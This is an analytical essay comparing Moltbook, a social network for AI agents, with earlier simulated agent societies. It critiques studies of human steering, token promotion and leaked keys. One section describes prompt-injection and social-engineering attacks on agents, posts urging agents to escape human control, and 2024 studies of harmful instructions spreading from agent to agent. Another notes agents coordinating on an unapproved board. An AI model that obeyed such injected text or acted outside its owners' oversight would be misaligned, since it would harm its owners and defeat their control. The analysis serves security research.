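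Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 29, 30, 31 and 30 minutes. The average is 30, the standard deviation is about 0.7, and the CoV is 0.02. Another agent leaves gaps of 5, 50, 12 and 53 minutes. The average is again 30, but the standard deviation is 21.7 and the CoV is 0.72. Li counts agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced, so even gaps as erratic as these fall in between. A CoV above 1 usually requires a burst of posts and then a long silence. These invented cases show how the test would classify different agents:

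| What happens | Gaps between posts | CoV | Li's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| The timer triggers every post | 29, 30, 31 and 30 minutes | 0.02 | Autonomous |
| The owner prompts posts at odd times | 5, 50, 12 and 53 minutes | 0.72 | Mixed |
| The owner prompts a burst of posts, then leaves | 2, 3, 5 and 110 minutes | 1.54 | Human-influenced |
| The timer triggers a post every half-hour, in working hours only | 16 gaps of 30 minutes and one of 16 hours | 2.58 | Human-influenced |
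| The timer triggers a post every four hours, but the site goes offline once | 20 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 hours | 1.44 | Human-influenced |

Li applied the test to posts from Moltbook's first two weeks, up to 10 February 2026. It classified 15.3 per cent of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and 29.9 per cent as mixed. The other 82 per cent of the 55,932 agents had posted too little to classify, so the test identified only 2.7 per cent of all agents as autonomous and 9.6 per cent as human-influenced.

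The bottom two rows of the table show how the test can go wrong, since nobody prompted either agent. Zhang and colleagues found that activity on Moltbook peaked during North American and European business hours, and took this as indirect evidence that people ran most of the agents interactively. But many owners presumably switch off their agent's computer at night, which would produce the same peaks.

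The heartbeat also schedules visits, while the test measures posts. If an agent decides afresh at each visit whether to post, and does so on a share p of its visits, then

CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent with no human involvement scores 0.71 if it posts on half its visits and 0.87 if it posts on a quarter of them. It would count as autonomous only if it posted on more than three quarters of its visits.

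Posts that an owner directed can just as easily be mistaken for autonomous ones. An owner can write "promote my token" into an agent's checklist once, and the agent will look autonomous because it then runs on a timer. In one group of posts in Li's data, about minting a token called CLAW, a high share of the authors (64 per cent) were classed as autonomous.

### The shutdown as a check

Li had no sample of agents known to be autonomous or human-prompted, so the main check on the method comes from an unplanned shutdown of Moltbook. The site went offline after security researchers found that its database was open to the public. Its operators reset every agent's access key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li concludes that human-operated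 agents came back first, as expected if the method works.

But the outage alone could have produced this result. Any agent that posted both before and after it has at least one very long gap in its record, which is enough to give an otherwise perfectly regular agent a CoV of 1.44. Agents that joined after the outage have no such gap. Li mentions no correction for this in describing the method.

The rest of the evidence from the shutdown is inconsistent:

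- The overall figure of 36.9 per cent matches an earlier version of the paper. In the current version the overall share is 54.8 per cent, so the contrast is smaller than it looks.
- Elsewhere in the paper, Li reports that the share of autonomous agents rose to 47.9 per cent in the days after the restart, and explains this by saying that timer-driven agents returned before the human operators did.
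- Li says the site was offline for 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart. A start one day later would fit, and the paper's introduction does give that date.

The other checks have weakened too. In the earlier version, dated 7 February, Li classed 26.5 per cent of agents as autonomous. Agents that posted irregularly were more likely to write promotional posts and to belong to X accounts without followers, which seemed to confirm that irregular timing meant human involvement. Five days later, using more than twice as many posts, a stricter threshold and a cruder measure of content, Li found no significant link between timing and either promotion or a lack of followers. Li acknowledges that the method now depends mainly on the shutdown.

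The test shows that few of the busier agents posted at regular intervals, but not how many of the others had a person telling them what to write.

### The origins of the famous posts

Li also traced six stories that had made Moltbook famous. For each, Li used a keyword search to find the earliest matching post or comment, then looked at its author's timing and at how common the subject was before and after the shutdown.

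| Story | Timing of the first author's posts | Fall in the subject's share after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are conscious | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Promotion of tokens | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold |
| A secret language for agents | Not classified | 1.6-fold |

Li stresses that none of the stories began with a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the accounts that started them could be classified, and only 15.3 per cent of classifiable agents count as autonomous. The chance that four classifiable agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones is 0.847⁴, or about 51 per cent. Three of the four accounts had irregular timing, which is also unremarkable because more than half of the classifiable agents did.

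The first post to contain a keyword may have little to do with the story that followed. Li's keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thinks a human probably wrote that post because it is too sophisticated to come from an "untrained system". Language models produce such posts easily, so its sophistication is not evidence of who wrote it.

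The fall in hostility to humans is the table's best evidence of human involvement. Hostile content dropped from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of posts, which suggests that it depended on a few people. It had never been common. Zhang and colleagues counted 13,644 posts friendly to humans and 646 hostile ones in the first nine days, a ratio of 21 to 1. The smaller falls are harder to interpret, because the site was growing fast and a subject's share can shrink when newcomers write about something else.

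The phrase "my human", which appeared in 17.2 per cent of posts before the shutdown, has a simpler explanation. Moltbook's operators steered agents towards it by suggesting in the platform's joining file that they share something they had helped their human with that day. Every agent that fetched the file received this suggestion.

Li also asked how long a person's influence lasts once other agents reply. In 267 threads deep enough to compare, posts by human-influenced authors averaged 119 words, direct replies 65 and replies to those replies 16. From this, Li calculated that human influence halves about every 0.6 steps down a thread. The calculation uses only post length, and replies are often shorter than the posts they answer. Showing that an owner's influence fades would require tracing the owner's ideas or phrases through the replies.

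### Owners and impostors

The open database is firmer evidence of what people could do on Moltbook. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone on the internet could read and change it. It contained the access keys of 1.5 million agents, and anyone with an agent's key could post in its name. The researchers also showed they could edit existing posts. They first contacted Moltbook late on 31 January, and the last of several fixes followed about three hours later. Posts from the site's first days may therefore have come from someone other than the agent or its owner.

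The database also listed about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 accounts each. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". That may fairly describe the registered accounts, since anyone could create them in bulk, but most of those accounts never posted. In the earlier version of the paper, Li found 22,020 agents that had posted or commented by 5 February and identified 18,651 owner accounts, or about 1.2 agents per owner. Ownership of the active agents was therefore much less concentrated than the average of 88 suggests.

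Some people did run fleets of agents that posted. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination among 13.7 per cent of agents, such as numbered names (141 in one series), duplicate posts or closely matching active hours. In Li's data, 31 per cent of the owner accounts had no followers on X, so some people may have registered their agents through several X accounts. If so, 1.2 agents per owner is an underestimate.

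A person could use Moltbook without an agent. Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* mentions that Wired reporter Reece Rogers posed as an agent and found it fairly easy with ChatGPT's help. Rogers sent Moltbook's server the same kind of commands that agents send.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, described to Fortune a middle category of posts, which an AI writes on a subject a person has chosen. In The Star's *What do AI chatbots discuss among themselves* (2026), for example, a reporter called Eve told her agent, EveMolty, to read Moltbook and then ask other agents how they used the site. EveMolty's posts had titles such as "Telemetry or Trust Theater? Show Your Agent Infrastructure Receipts". Eve had chosen the subject, but the wording was probably not hers.

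The middle category is hard to detect even when the facts in a post are true. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* discusses an agent called Emma that told a story from the previous year, before most owners could have installed OpenClaw. When other agents were sceptical, Emma pointed to a Reddit post by its owner, which was genuine, eight months old and about an assistant named Emma. The agent may have found the story in its files, or the owner may have suggested it, and the Moltbook post would look the same either way.

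### Tokens and manufactured attention

Some owners had a financial reason to steer their agents. A cryptocurrency called MOLT appeared alongside Moltbook and rose by more than 1,800 per cent within a day. Its price depended partly on the site's fame, so holders could profit from a startling screenshot. According to Li, Stewart found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the site. Journalists also linked several high-profile Moltbook accounts to people with something to promote.

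Promoters used two methods. Some relied on prominent accounts, whose standing came from karma. Karma was a poor guide to an account's audience. In one record that Wiz published, an agent called KingMolt had 502,223 points and 18 followers. While outsiders could change the database, they may also have been able to change scores, and Wiz warned that votes and karma from that period might be unreliable. Such changes could explain why some top accounts had more points than their few posts could have earned.

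Other promoters relied on repetition. Zhang and colleagues found that 136 accounts had posted an identical command for minting CLAW 2,411 times by 5 February, a few days before many more such commands appeared. These posts had an average score of 1.3, so other agents hardly rewarded them. But the promoters didn't need other agents to like the posts, because they expected tokens in return for posting the command.

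Zhang and colleagues report that 55.5 per cent of all posts contained a word related to cryptocurrency. This figure greatly overstates cryptocurrency activity on the site because their search included "molt", which is part of the site's name and appears in 44,094 posts. Only 35 posts explicitly discussed the MOLT token, and the cryptocurrency submolt had 1,453 posts.

Promoters also seem to have been the most persistent members. Just after the shutdown, promotional content rose from 20 to 28 per cent of posts in Li's data, while greetings and personal updates fell by 60 per cent. Owners who hoped to make money had more reason to reconnect their agents than those who had joined for fun. However, a language model labelled the posts, and Li did not check its labels against human judgments.

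The largest campaign in Li's data promoted no obvious product. Four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 131,399 comments, or 32 per cent of all those collected by 5 February. Nearly all the comments with a readable date were from that day. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts. The timing supports a common script, but Li also considers several operators possible because the comments were more varied than a typical agent's.

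This campaign distorts the results of any study that treats each comment as a sign of an agent's interest. It also matters for research on attacks, because three of the four accounts wrote posts that Zhang and colleagues present as the most successful attacks on the site.

### Persuasion, injection and the sixfold figure

Most accounts of Moltbook mention two kinds of attack. In prompt injection, an attacker writes text intended to make a model treat it as an order from its owner. In social engineering, the attacker tries to persuade the agent as a con artist would a person. Zhang and colleagues searched posts and comments for wording typical of seven kinds of attack and found 15,915 matches, between 3 and 4 per cent of the content.

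Social engineering made up 31.9 per cent of the matches (roughly 5,100 cases) and prompt injection 3.7 per cent (roughly 590). Zhang and colleagues write that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection, but these figures measure how often the wording occurred, not how often either method worked.

The largest category, with 61.5 per cent of the matches, was "API injection", meaning text that contains suspicious server commands. Agents use server commands for everything they do on Moltbook, and the joining file is full of them, so a search for such patterns will probably pick up many harmless technical posts along with real attacks. The "social engineering" matches may also include harmless posts, because many agents wrote about autonomy without trying to manipulate anyone.

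Zhang and colleagues also report that attack posts averaged 309 points, compared with 51 for other posts. They conclude that the platform amplifies hostile content. Their four top examples include a post titled "NUCLEAR WAR", with 730,718 points, and several that urge agents to free themselves from human control.

Agents voting once each could hardly have produced those scores. In the same data, only 10,037 agents were active in the busiest 24 hours, and another post describes a flaw in the voting system. No post in Zerhoudi and colleagues' later, larger dataset has more than 7,858 upvotes, so Moltbook may have removed the excess votes. EnronEnjoyer, MilkMan and SlimeZone wrote three of the four posts, and whoever ran those accounts may also have inflated the votes.

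The sixfold figure depends heavily on how many of the four top posts it includes. Those four have 2.8 million points, but the averages in the paper imply about 5,600 attack posts with a combined 1.7 million, so at most two of the four can have been part of the comparison. If two were, the remaining attack posts averaged between 50 and 80 points, not much more than other posts. Attack posts also averaged 8.0 comments, compared with 3.8 for other posts, but a few threads with thousands of comments could account for much of that difference. Comparing the medians would show whether the typical attack post did better than the typical post of any other kind.

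Zhang and colleagues classed 17.0 per cent of responses to attack posts as philosophical engagement, 7.5 per cent as defensive (a warning or a report) and 4.9 per cent as compliant. They suggest that training models to be thoughtful conversationalists makes them treat a manipulative post as an interesting idea. This is plausible for models that seldom disagree with anyone. But an agent can discuss a manifesto without acting on it, and "compliant" describes only what the agent wrote.

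### Shared instructions and warnings

Agents on Moltbook also gave each other practical advice, some of which might be dangerous to follow. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for such advice by searching 39,026 posts for terms such as "run", "use", "should" and "how to". They labelled a post "action-inducing" if it contained any term on their list, and 18.4 per cent did.

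The paper's title refers to risky instructions, but its method does not measure risk. It would count a post saying that agents should thank their owners as well as one telling them to install unknown software. The 18.4 per cent figure is best read as the share of posts with some directive wording, and only a fraction of those posts can have been dangerous.

Manik and Wang then sorted 5,712 comments, also by keyword. Most were neutral, and agreement was more common than warnings. Warnings made up a larger share of comments on action-inducing posts than on other posts, and abuse was rare on both. Manik and Wang interpret this as agents regulating one another without human oversight.

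Manik and Wang's keywords for a warning include "unsafe" and "risky", which would also appear in a friendly discussion of a post about security. Such posts probably contain more instructions than most, so their subject alone could produce the pattern. Manik and Wang also assume that autonomous agents wrote everything in the dataset, but the open database and the Wired reporter's visit show that people could have written some of it.

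Even so, agents probably warned each other sometimes. Zhang and colleagues used a separate set of patterns to find defensive replies, and the agents that complained about token commands behaved similarly. A warning helps only if the agent at risk reads it before acting, and neither team could see what agents did on their owners' computers. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they don't know whether any agent carried out an instruction it had read.

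### Leaked credentials

Owners give their agents access keys, which work like passwords for other services. An agent that posts a key reveals it to every reader. Zhang and colleagues found 572 pieces of text from 101 agents that looked like access keys, at least one of them in the format Anthropic uses. The researchers did not report testing whether any worked, so some may have been examples or fakes.

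Their total of 25,376 "potential security issues" is much less alarming than it sounds. It includes 6,128 references to system prompts, which an agent could produce just by mentioning its persona file, SOUL.md. One agent accounted for 8,118 matches, mostly internet addresses and technical settings.

Wiz also found 4,060 private conversations between agents in the open database. Some contained credentials for other companies' services, including unencrypted OpenAI keys. Wiz did not report testing these credentials either. The agents, or the owners directing them, had apparently treated the messages as confidential, but the fault in the database let anyone read them.

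By far the largest leak came from the website itself, which exposed 1.5 million agents' keys and about 35,000 email addresses without anyone having to trick an agent. Wiz traced the exposure to a single missing security setting. Schlicht had said publicly that he had an AI write all of the site's code.

### What security researchers had tested by 2024

Smallville and *Project Sid* had no attackers, but other researchers were already studying attacks on groups of agents. In February 2024, Gu and colleagues published *Agent Smith*, which simulated up to a million agents chatting in pairs. They compromised one agent, and harmful behaviour spread from it to almost all the others within a few dozen rounds. Each compromised agent met only one other agent per round, so the number of compromised agents could at most double each round and would need at least 20 rounds to reach a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576).

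A month later, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi showed in a laboratory that a malicious message could pass between AI email assistants, causing them to send spam or disclose personal data. In October 2024, Lee and Tiwari reported in *Prompt Infection* that harmful instructions could also spread through teams of agents, even when the agents did not share all their messages.

These security experiments came closer to Moltbook's dangers than the simulated towns did. They treated text from another agent as a possible threat, and a compromised agent as a danger to its owner as well as to the conversation. *Project Sid* also showed ideas spreading by word of mouth, but the effects were harmless, such as a villager talking about spaghetti. The security experiments are a better precedent for attacks on Moltbook, although *The Moltbook Files* (2026), a later dataset paper, names simulated societies as the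 network's closest antecedents.

The 2024 studies concentrated on instructions that spread by themselves from a single compromised agent. On Moltbook, the abuse that researchers later documented was mostly people using many accounts, repeating the same text and inflating scores, and they also recorded one badly configured database. People who could register thousands of accounts or post as any agent had little need for such instructions.

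Such instructions may still have spread on Moltbook. Zhang and colleagues' search would miss an instruction in unusual wording, and it could not follow one from a post into an agent's memory and out again. The flood of token commands, for example, could have come from agents passing an instruction along or from owners chasing free tokens. Telling the two apart would require the agents' own logs.

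### Verdicts on outsiders

The basic pattern of steering, in which an agent pursues a person's aims among other agents, gets the verdict "planted". The Smallville pharmacist ran for office because a user told him to, and *Project Sid*'s priests preached because researchers had written their mission. Both simulations suggested that agents would carry such orders into their dealings with others, and EveMolty did. Neither simulation modelled thousands of owners with competing aims, or people posing as agents. Researchers always know who gave an order in a sandbox, so the dispute over who was really speaking on Moltbook could not have arisen there.

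The simulations did not model token promotion. Minecraft villagers could trade and campaign, but nobody outside the game stood to make money from what the villagers said. There was a real precedent, though, because Truth Terminal had already promoted a token on X in 2024.

The towns again get "not modelled" for attacks. In the security studies, researchers planted the first harmful instruction, but its spread from agent to agent was not planted. The studies were right that agents would meet hostile text from strangers. Nobody has measured the spread of such instructions on Moltbook, so it is undecided whether the studies anticipated that too. One anonymous account tried something close to the necessary test. Zhang and colleagues report that it published a post with a hidden but harmless instruction to reply with a code word, which would reveal the agents that obeyed, but they do not report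 how many did.

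## Why the simulations hit some patterns and missed others

The comparison so far has produced these verdicts:

| Pattern | Simulation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up an acquaintance | Smallville | Contradicted |
| Holding a gathering | Smallville | Idea planted; inviting and preparing anticipated |
| Seldom disagreeing | Smallville | Anticipated |
| Religion | *Project Sid* | Planted |
| Talk about being an AI | Smallville, *Project Sid* | Not modelled, though the Infinite Backrooms anticipated it |
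| Following written rules | *Project Sid* | Anticipated, in a narrow sense |
| Division of labour | *Project Sid* | Lasting roles planted; variety of roles weakly contradicted |
| Unequal attention | The 2023 network simulation | Anticipated |
| Shared conventions | The naming game | Anticipated where matching pays; otherwise not modelled |
| Growing alike through discussion | Opinion simulations | Contradicted for subjects; undecided for opinions |
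| Spread and splitting of attitudes | *S³*, Chuang and colleagues | Planted |
| Herding | *OASIS* | Undecided |
| Carrying out a person's orders among other agents | Smallville, *Project Sid* | Planted |
| Promoting tokens | Smallville, *Project Sid* | Not modelled |
| Attacks through posts | Smallville, *Project Sid* | Not modelled; undecided for the security studies |

Researchers built some patterns into the simulations and left others out, and most of the patterns the simulations anticipated are ones that agreeable models and growing networks tend to produce anyway. The contradictions are harder to explain. Smallville's agents kept up acquaintances and *Project Sid*'s identical villagers took up different work, but Moltbook's agents seldom did either. The difference could come from the scaffold, the agents' memory, Moltbook agents' lack of a reason to deal with one another, or the way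 researchers ran and reported the simulations.

### The scaffold

Both towns ran on elaborate scaffolds, and the researchers behind each tested versions with parts removed. Park and colleagues interviewed Smallville's agents one at a time about their character, memories, plans, reactions and reflections. People ranked the answers from different versions of the scaffold by how believable they were, and the researchers converted the rankings into ratings, much like those chess players get from wins and losses. The full scaffold scored 29.89, compared with 21.21 for a version without memory, planning or reflection.

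These ratings come from interviews with single agents, and an agent can describe its friendships believably without ever going to see a friend. Answers that crowdworkers wrote in character scored only 22.95, so the rating also doesn't measure how closely an agent resembles a person.

*Project Sid*'s ablations bear more directly on social behaviour. Without the social awareness module, villagers did not settle into lasting roles. *Project Sid* also reports that in the four-hour run with 50 agents, relationships stayed more neutral without the social modules, with less affection and less dislike. Only agents with the modules got better at judging how likeable others were as they spent longer dealing with them.

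One could argue that these stripped-down runs were a better guide to how Moltbook's agents would behave than the headline runs were. OpenClaw has nothing like *Project Sid*'s social awareness module, and agents that form no strong ties and have no fixed occupation sound a lot like Moltbook's.

But the argument has several weaknesses. Smallville can't support it, because Park and colleagues never ran the town without memory, planning and reflection. *Project Sid*'s relationship scores come from a language model that rated agents' written summaries of each other from 0 (hate) to 10 (love). These scores don't show whether agents reply to each other, since an agent with a neutral opinion of its neighbour may still answer every message. The prediction is also easy to get right. Removing a part built to produce relationships will usually weaken them, and almost any disappointing network can be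 described as having weaker relationships.

A newer simulation suggests that agents can form lasting ties without these modules. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) gave 50 agents fixed personas and a memory that the agents wrote themselves, but no task. The agents could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces. They woke when they received a notification or when a timer, much like OpenClaw's heartbeat, fired after 30 minutes without activity. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point, for about 70 hours each time.

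Each time, almost all the agents were in contact in the first hours, and then most pairs stopped talking. In any hour, 56.5 per cent of the pairs in recent contact stopped talking, while 4.2 per cent reached their seventh consecutive hour of contact, the point at which the researchers count a pair as sustained. So about one in 14 spells of contact became sustained. Reciprocity in private messages was 82 per cent.

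"Sustained" is a modest standard. The paper puts the chance that such a pair will still be in contact an hour later at about 81 to 90 per cent, so the pair could expect another four to nine hours of contact. Private messages also invite replies in a way that comments on public posts do not, so the 82 per cent is not comparable with Moltbook's 3 to 20 per cent. Still, these agents had no social awareness module, and some kept returning to the same partner for half a day.

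When Alisch and colleagues left their agents only the public feed, the agents formed larger groups and more sustained pairs, so the feed itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. Moltbook's feed is more crowded. In the week before 25 February, agents wrote 12,176 posts a day, or 25 about every three minutes. An agent that read the 25 newest posts every half-hour would have seen only a tenth of what its acquaintances wrote. Sorting the feed differently would change this figure, but in a world of 50 agents, an agent can hardly avoid meeting the same ones again.

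The evidence therefore gives the scaffold explanation some support, though more for the effect of what agents see than for the effect of a missing social module. Researchers could test the module's effect by adding one to half of a group of otherwise identical OpenClaw agents on Moltbook and comparing how often each half returns to earlier contacts. They could test the effect of crowding by rerunning Alisch and colleagues' simulation with 5,000 agents instead of 50.

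### What agents remember

Studies of Moltbook disagree about whether its agents have memory. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that the agents have no memory that persists across sessions, and list this as one of the differences from simulated agents. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou mark Moltbook's agents as having memory and those in Smallville and *Project Sid* as having none. They are wrong about the two simulations, since the memory stream was central to Smallville's design and *Project Sid*'s agents had a memory module.

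OpenClaw's documentation answers most of the question for agents that run on it. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what the software saves to disk in plain text files. MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions, and a dated file holds each day's notes. According to an earlier copy of that page, from May 2026, the software loaded MEMORY.md at the start of every direct-message session and automatically loaded the notes from that day and the day before. The agent has to search for anything older.

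A visit to Moltbook did not normally start a new session for an OpenClaw agent. On 16 January 2026, twelve days before Moltbook opened, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) described the heartbeat as running in the agent's main session, where it talks to its owner. A copy of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* from October gives the same default. An agent that visited at noon would therefore usually have still had its 11:30 visit in its context, unless the session had restarted or the software had condensed the older text into a summary. The idea that the agents had no memory may come from the line "You wake up fresh each session" in *AGENTS.md*, OpenClaw's default file of operating rules.

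The option to run each heartbeat in a fresh session came later. A note attached to OpenClaw's *Generated Docs Artifacts* (2026) dates it to 14 March, five days after Zerhoudi and colleagues' data end. Owners could already run other scheduled jobs in fresh sessions, so some agents probably visited Moltbook that way. But "no persistent memory" is wrong as a general description of OpenClaw agents in those weeks.

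Zerhoudi and colleagues' case is stronger when applied to what agents remember about each other. Smallville's software recorded every encounter automatically, whereas OpenClaw relies on the model to select what to write down. Moltbook had agents add an entry to their checklist, and the only information it instructed them to save was the time of their last visit. Agents could still have kept notes on whom they had met.

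OpenClaw has since added a background process that moves useful notes into MEMORY.md, and its documentation cites the Smallville research as an influence. The process excludes material from untrusted sources, which presumably include posts by strangers' agents. This exclusion is a defence against manipulation, but it may also make it harder for an agent to remember agents it has met on Moltbook.

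Memory can change how an agent behaves. Alisch and colleagues swapped memories between an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona and other agents. On personality tests, each agent moved about 60 per cent of the way towards the one whose memories it received, slightly further than when the researchers swapped personas instead. All 20 pairs involved the same authoritarian agent, so a milder character might have had less effect. The researchers also didn't run a version of their world without memory, so they can't say whether the sustained pairs depended on it.

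Wilson and colleagues wiped the memories of two of their 13 agents on Moltbook before every session. Of the agents that had to check each action first, the one without memory posted in 11 communities, compared with four for the one with memory. Of the agents free to act, the one without memory posted in five, compared with eight for the one with memory. The differences could easily be chance, because each condition had only one agent and the effects went in opposite directions. Wilson and colleagues did not report whether agents with memory returned to the same contacts more often, which is the relevant question here.

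Poor memory also can't explain why so few agents answered comments on their own posts. In the spring of 2026, Moltbook's server offered each agent a list of notifications, and the checklist that Wilson and colleagues wrote instructs agents to read that list at the start of every session. An agent can answer a comment in front of it without remembering the commenter. A good test would give all agents the same notifications and have half of them keep a short file on every agent they had dealt with. If the agents lacked memory, the half with files should seek out old contacts more often, but both halves should answer notifications at about the same rate.

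### A reason to deal with one another

Isabella needed guests for her party, *Project Sid*'s villagers had to build an efficient community, and its priests had to win converts, whereas Moltbook's agents mostly had a checklist to follow. Moltbook's instruction files encouraged agents to take part, with phrases such as "be the friend who shows up", but Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that the site offered them no reward or practical motive for doing so. Agents therefore had little reason to go back and look for answers.

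Agents that did have a common purpose often interacted intensively. AI Village's agents worked together for weeks on their event, and Moltbook's agents produced huge numbers of uniform token commands when they could earn tokens. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents with a common task had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved.

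Lasting contact does not require a shared goal, though. The agents in Alisch and colleagues' simulation had none and still formed sustained pairs in all ten runs. In Smallville, Sam asked Latoya how her photography project was going, although he had nothing to gain from it. Goals may instead affect how many others an agent stays in contact with. Alisch and colleagues expect a shared task to broaden the network because agents would need more partners, but they did not test this.

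Moltbook may have a few lasting pairs despite its low overall reciprocity. Alisch and colleagues would expect most contacts in a network without a shared goal to end and a few to continue, and those few would barely change an average over more than a million links. Counting how many of Moltbook's reciprocal pairs were still in contact seven hours or seven days later would show whether Moltbook resembles the newer simulation more than it seems to.

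Goals probably best explain the missing division of labour, since roles are of little use when there is no work to share. To separate the effect of goals from the effects of memory and scaffold, researchers could run the same agents in the same world with and without a task too large for one agent. They would also have to make the task equally easy to do by posting alone, or the agents might talk more only because the task required it.

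### Single runs, short runs and striking episodes

Some of the disagreement between the towns and Moltbook may come from how researchers measured them. Smallville and the religion experiment in *Project Sid* each ran once, but Alisch and colleagues ran their world ten times, so they could measure how much such results vary between runs. Of 37 measures, such as how clustered the network was and how often pairs of agents formed sustained ties, 32 were stable across the ten runs. The number of pairs that formed in at least five of the runs was also 2.7 times what one would expect from how sociable each agent was.

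This suggests that a single run can be a fair guide to the general shape of a society, but a poor one to who talks to whom. The results were stable only while the model, personas and platforms stayed the same. When the researchers changed the model or personas, agents in some versions kept many more partners, and the number of recurring pairs no longer exceeded what chance would produce. A few runs with other models and personas would have helped *Project Sid* more than ten identical reruns. Alisch and colleagues also have not released their simulated world, which is proprietary software, so other researchers can't easily check it.

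Short runs are a more serious problem. In all ten worlds, contact was broadest at the start and then shrank to a low level, so a simulation that stops early records agents at their most sociable. Smallville ran for two game days, and most of *Project Sid*'s experiments ran for 20 minutes to four hours. Smallville's measure made this worse because it counted whom agents knew of, and that number hardly falls when they stop talking. The decline in reciprocity on Moltbook fits the same pattern, though it has other possible causes.

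If duration explains the difference, a longer run of Smallville should look more like Moltbook. Park and colleagues published their code, so one of the easier tests would be to run the town for a month and count conversations per day as well as acquaintances. It would also show whether agents still follow up on earlier conversations in the fourth week, as Sam did when he asked Latoya about her photographs.

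Researchers and journalists also tend to report the most striking episodes first, which makes simulations and live networks look more alike than they are. The Smallville paper says in its abstract that agents coordinated to arrive at the party together, but mentions only in the body that seven of the 12 invited agents stayed away. On Moltbook, a lobster-themed religion with very few posts became one of the site's best-known features. Anyone who compares the party with the religion is therefore mostly comparing what people chose to retell.

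The size of Moltbook adds to this effect. If one agent in 10,000 would start a religion unprompted, about 18 of Moltbook's roughly 185,000 active agents would do so. The chance of seeing even one among Smallville's 25 agents would be 0.25 per cent, and just under 5 per cent among the 480 villagers without a creed in *Project Sid*. A small simulation can therefore miss a rare but striking event and still be right about how agents usually behave.

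However, selection does not explain the contradictions, because the findings on reciprocity and profiles come from counts over the whole site, not from memorable posts. To remove selection, researchers would have to choose the measures before a simulation starts, report all of them, and then apply the same measures to the live network.

### Different models

The models changed between 2023 and 2026, and some of the results may have changed with them. *Project Sid* reports that its agents collected an average of 17 different items in half an hour of Minecraft with GPT-4o, which it describes as impossible with older models. The model can therefore limit which social roles emerge, because agents that can't make basic tools won't become blacksmiths, however good their social modules are.

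But newer models are not always less sociable, so model change alone can't explain why Moltbook's agents dropped their contacts. Most of the simulation by Alisch and colleagues ran on Qwen3.5, a model from February 2026, and agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, from September, kept more lasting partners than those on Qwen3.5. Generalising from one model is still risky. In the main version of the simulation, pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions in their first two hours of contact were more likely to last, but this did not hold in ten runs with Llama 4 Scout.

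The mix of models in a simulation also affects which agents receive comments. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, built a small social network and gave its agents the names, self-descriptions and earlier posts of real Moltbook agents. They divided 20 to 40 agents among two, three or four models and rotated the models so that the same persona ran on different ones. In the 94 runs with two or three models that included gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, agents running on it received on average 1.42 times their proportional share of comments. A persona received 23 per cent fewer comments per post when it ran on Magistral-Small, from the French company Mistral, than on gpt-oss-20b.

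In networks with two models, an agent's model accounted for 10.2 per cent of the variation in comments per post and its persona for 8.6 per cent. With four models, the figures were 31.7 and 5.6 per cent. Roytburg and Ippolito conclude that the effect of the model grows with the number of models, but the choice of models could also explain the rise. Every four-model run included both gpt-oss-20b, the most popular model, and Magistral-Small, the least popular, while only one of the ten possible pairs of the five tested models contains both.

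These results and those of Wilson and colleagues could both be right, although they seem to conflict. Wilson and colleagues found that persona files had a larger effect on Moltbook than models did, but they measured what agents wrote and used personas designed to differ as much as possible. Roytburg and Ippolito measured how much attention agents received and used thinner, more ordinary personas. They also found that knowing an agent's model barely helped predict attention once they knew the style and length of its posts, so the other agents were probably responding to the writing.

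Smallville and the 2023 network simulation could not have shown the effects of differences between models, because every agent in them ran on the same model. Such differences might partly explain why some agents become popular on Moltbook, but nobody has tested that, since outsiders rarely know which model is behind an account. Rerunning Smallville's code on several current models, and then on a mixture of them, would separate the effects of changing the model from those of changing the scaffold. If the agents still kept in touch with their acquaintances, the newer models would not be the cause of Moltbook's empty threads.

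### Moltbook in a sandbox

The most direct way to compare these explanations would be to run a copy of Moltbook in a sandbox, using the instruction files its agents fetched. No 2026 study seems to have done this. Roytburg and Ippolito came closest, but they wrote their own prompts, and their agents could not vote. At each turn, their software reminded an agent of its "friends", the agents it had dealt with most, and of the replies it had received. Moltbook's checklist did not ask agents to answer the replies they received until March. Reminding agents of their friends would make lasting ties more likely, so this simulation can't show whether such ties would form without the reminders.

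*How to Model AI Agents as Personas?* (2026) instead builds five personas from 41,300 Moltbook posts and has them interact. A single model generated all five, and the paper leaves open whether the differences between them would last over longer conversations. Even if they did, five composite personas are too few to reproduce how a crowd behaves.

The materials for a proper replication exist. OpenClaw is free, and the Wayback Machine holds 41 snapshots of the instruction files. Researchers could set up a private server that accepts the same commands as Moltbook, give 50 agents the default persona and the early February versions of those files, and let them run for 40 days. The agents would have no owners giving them orders, no scripts and no tokens to promote.

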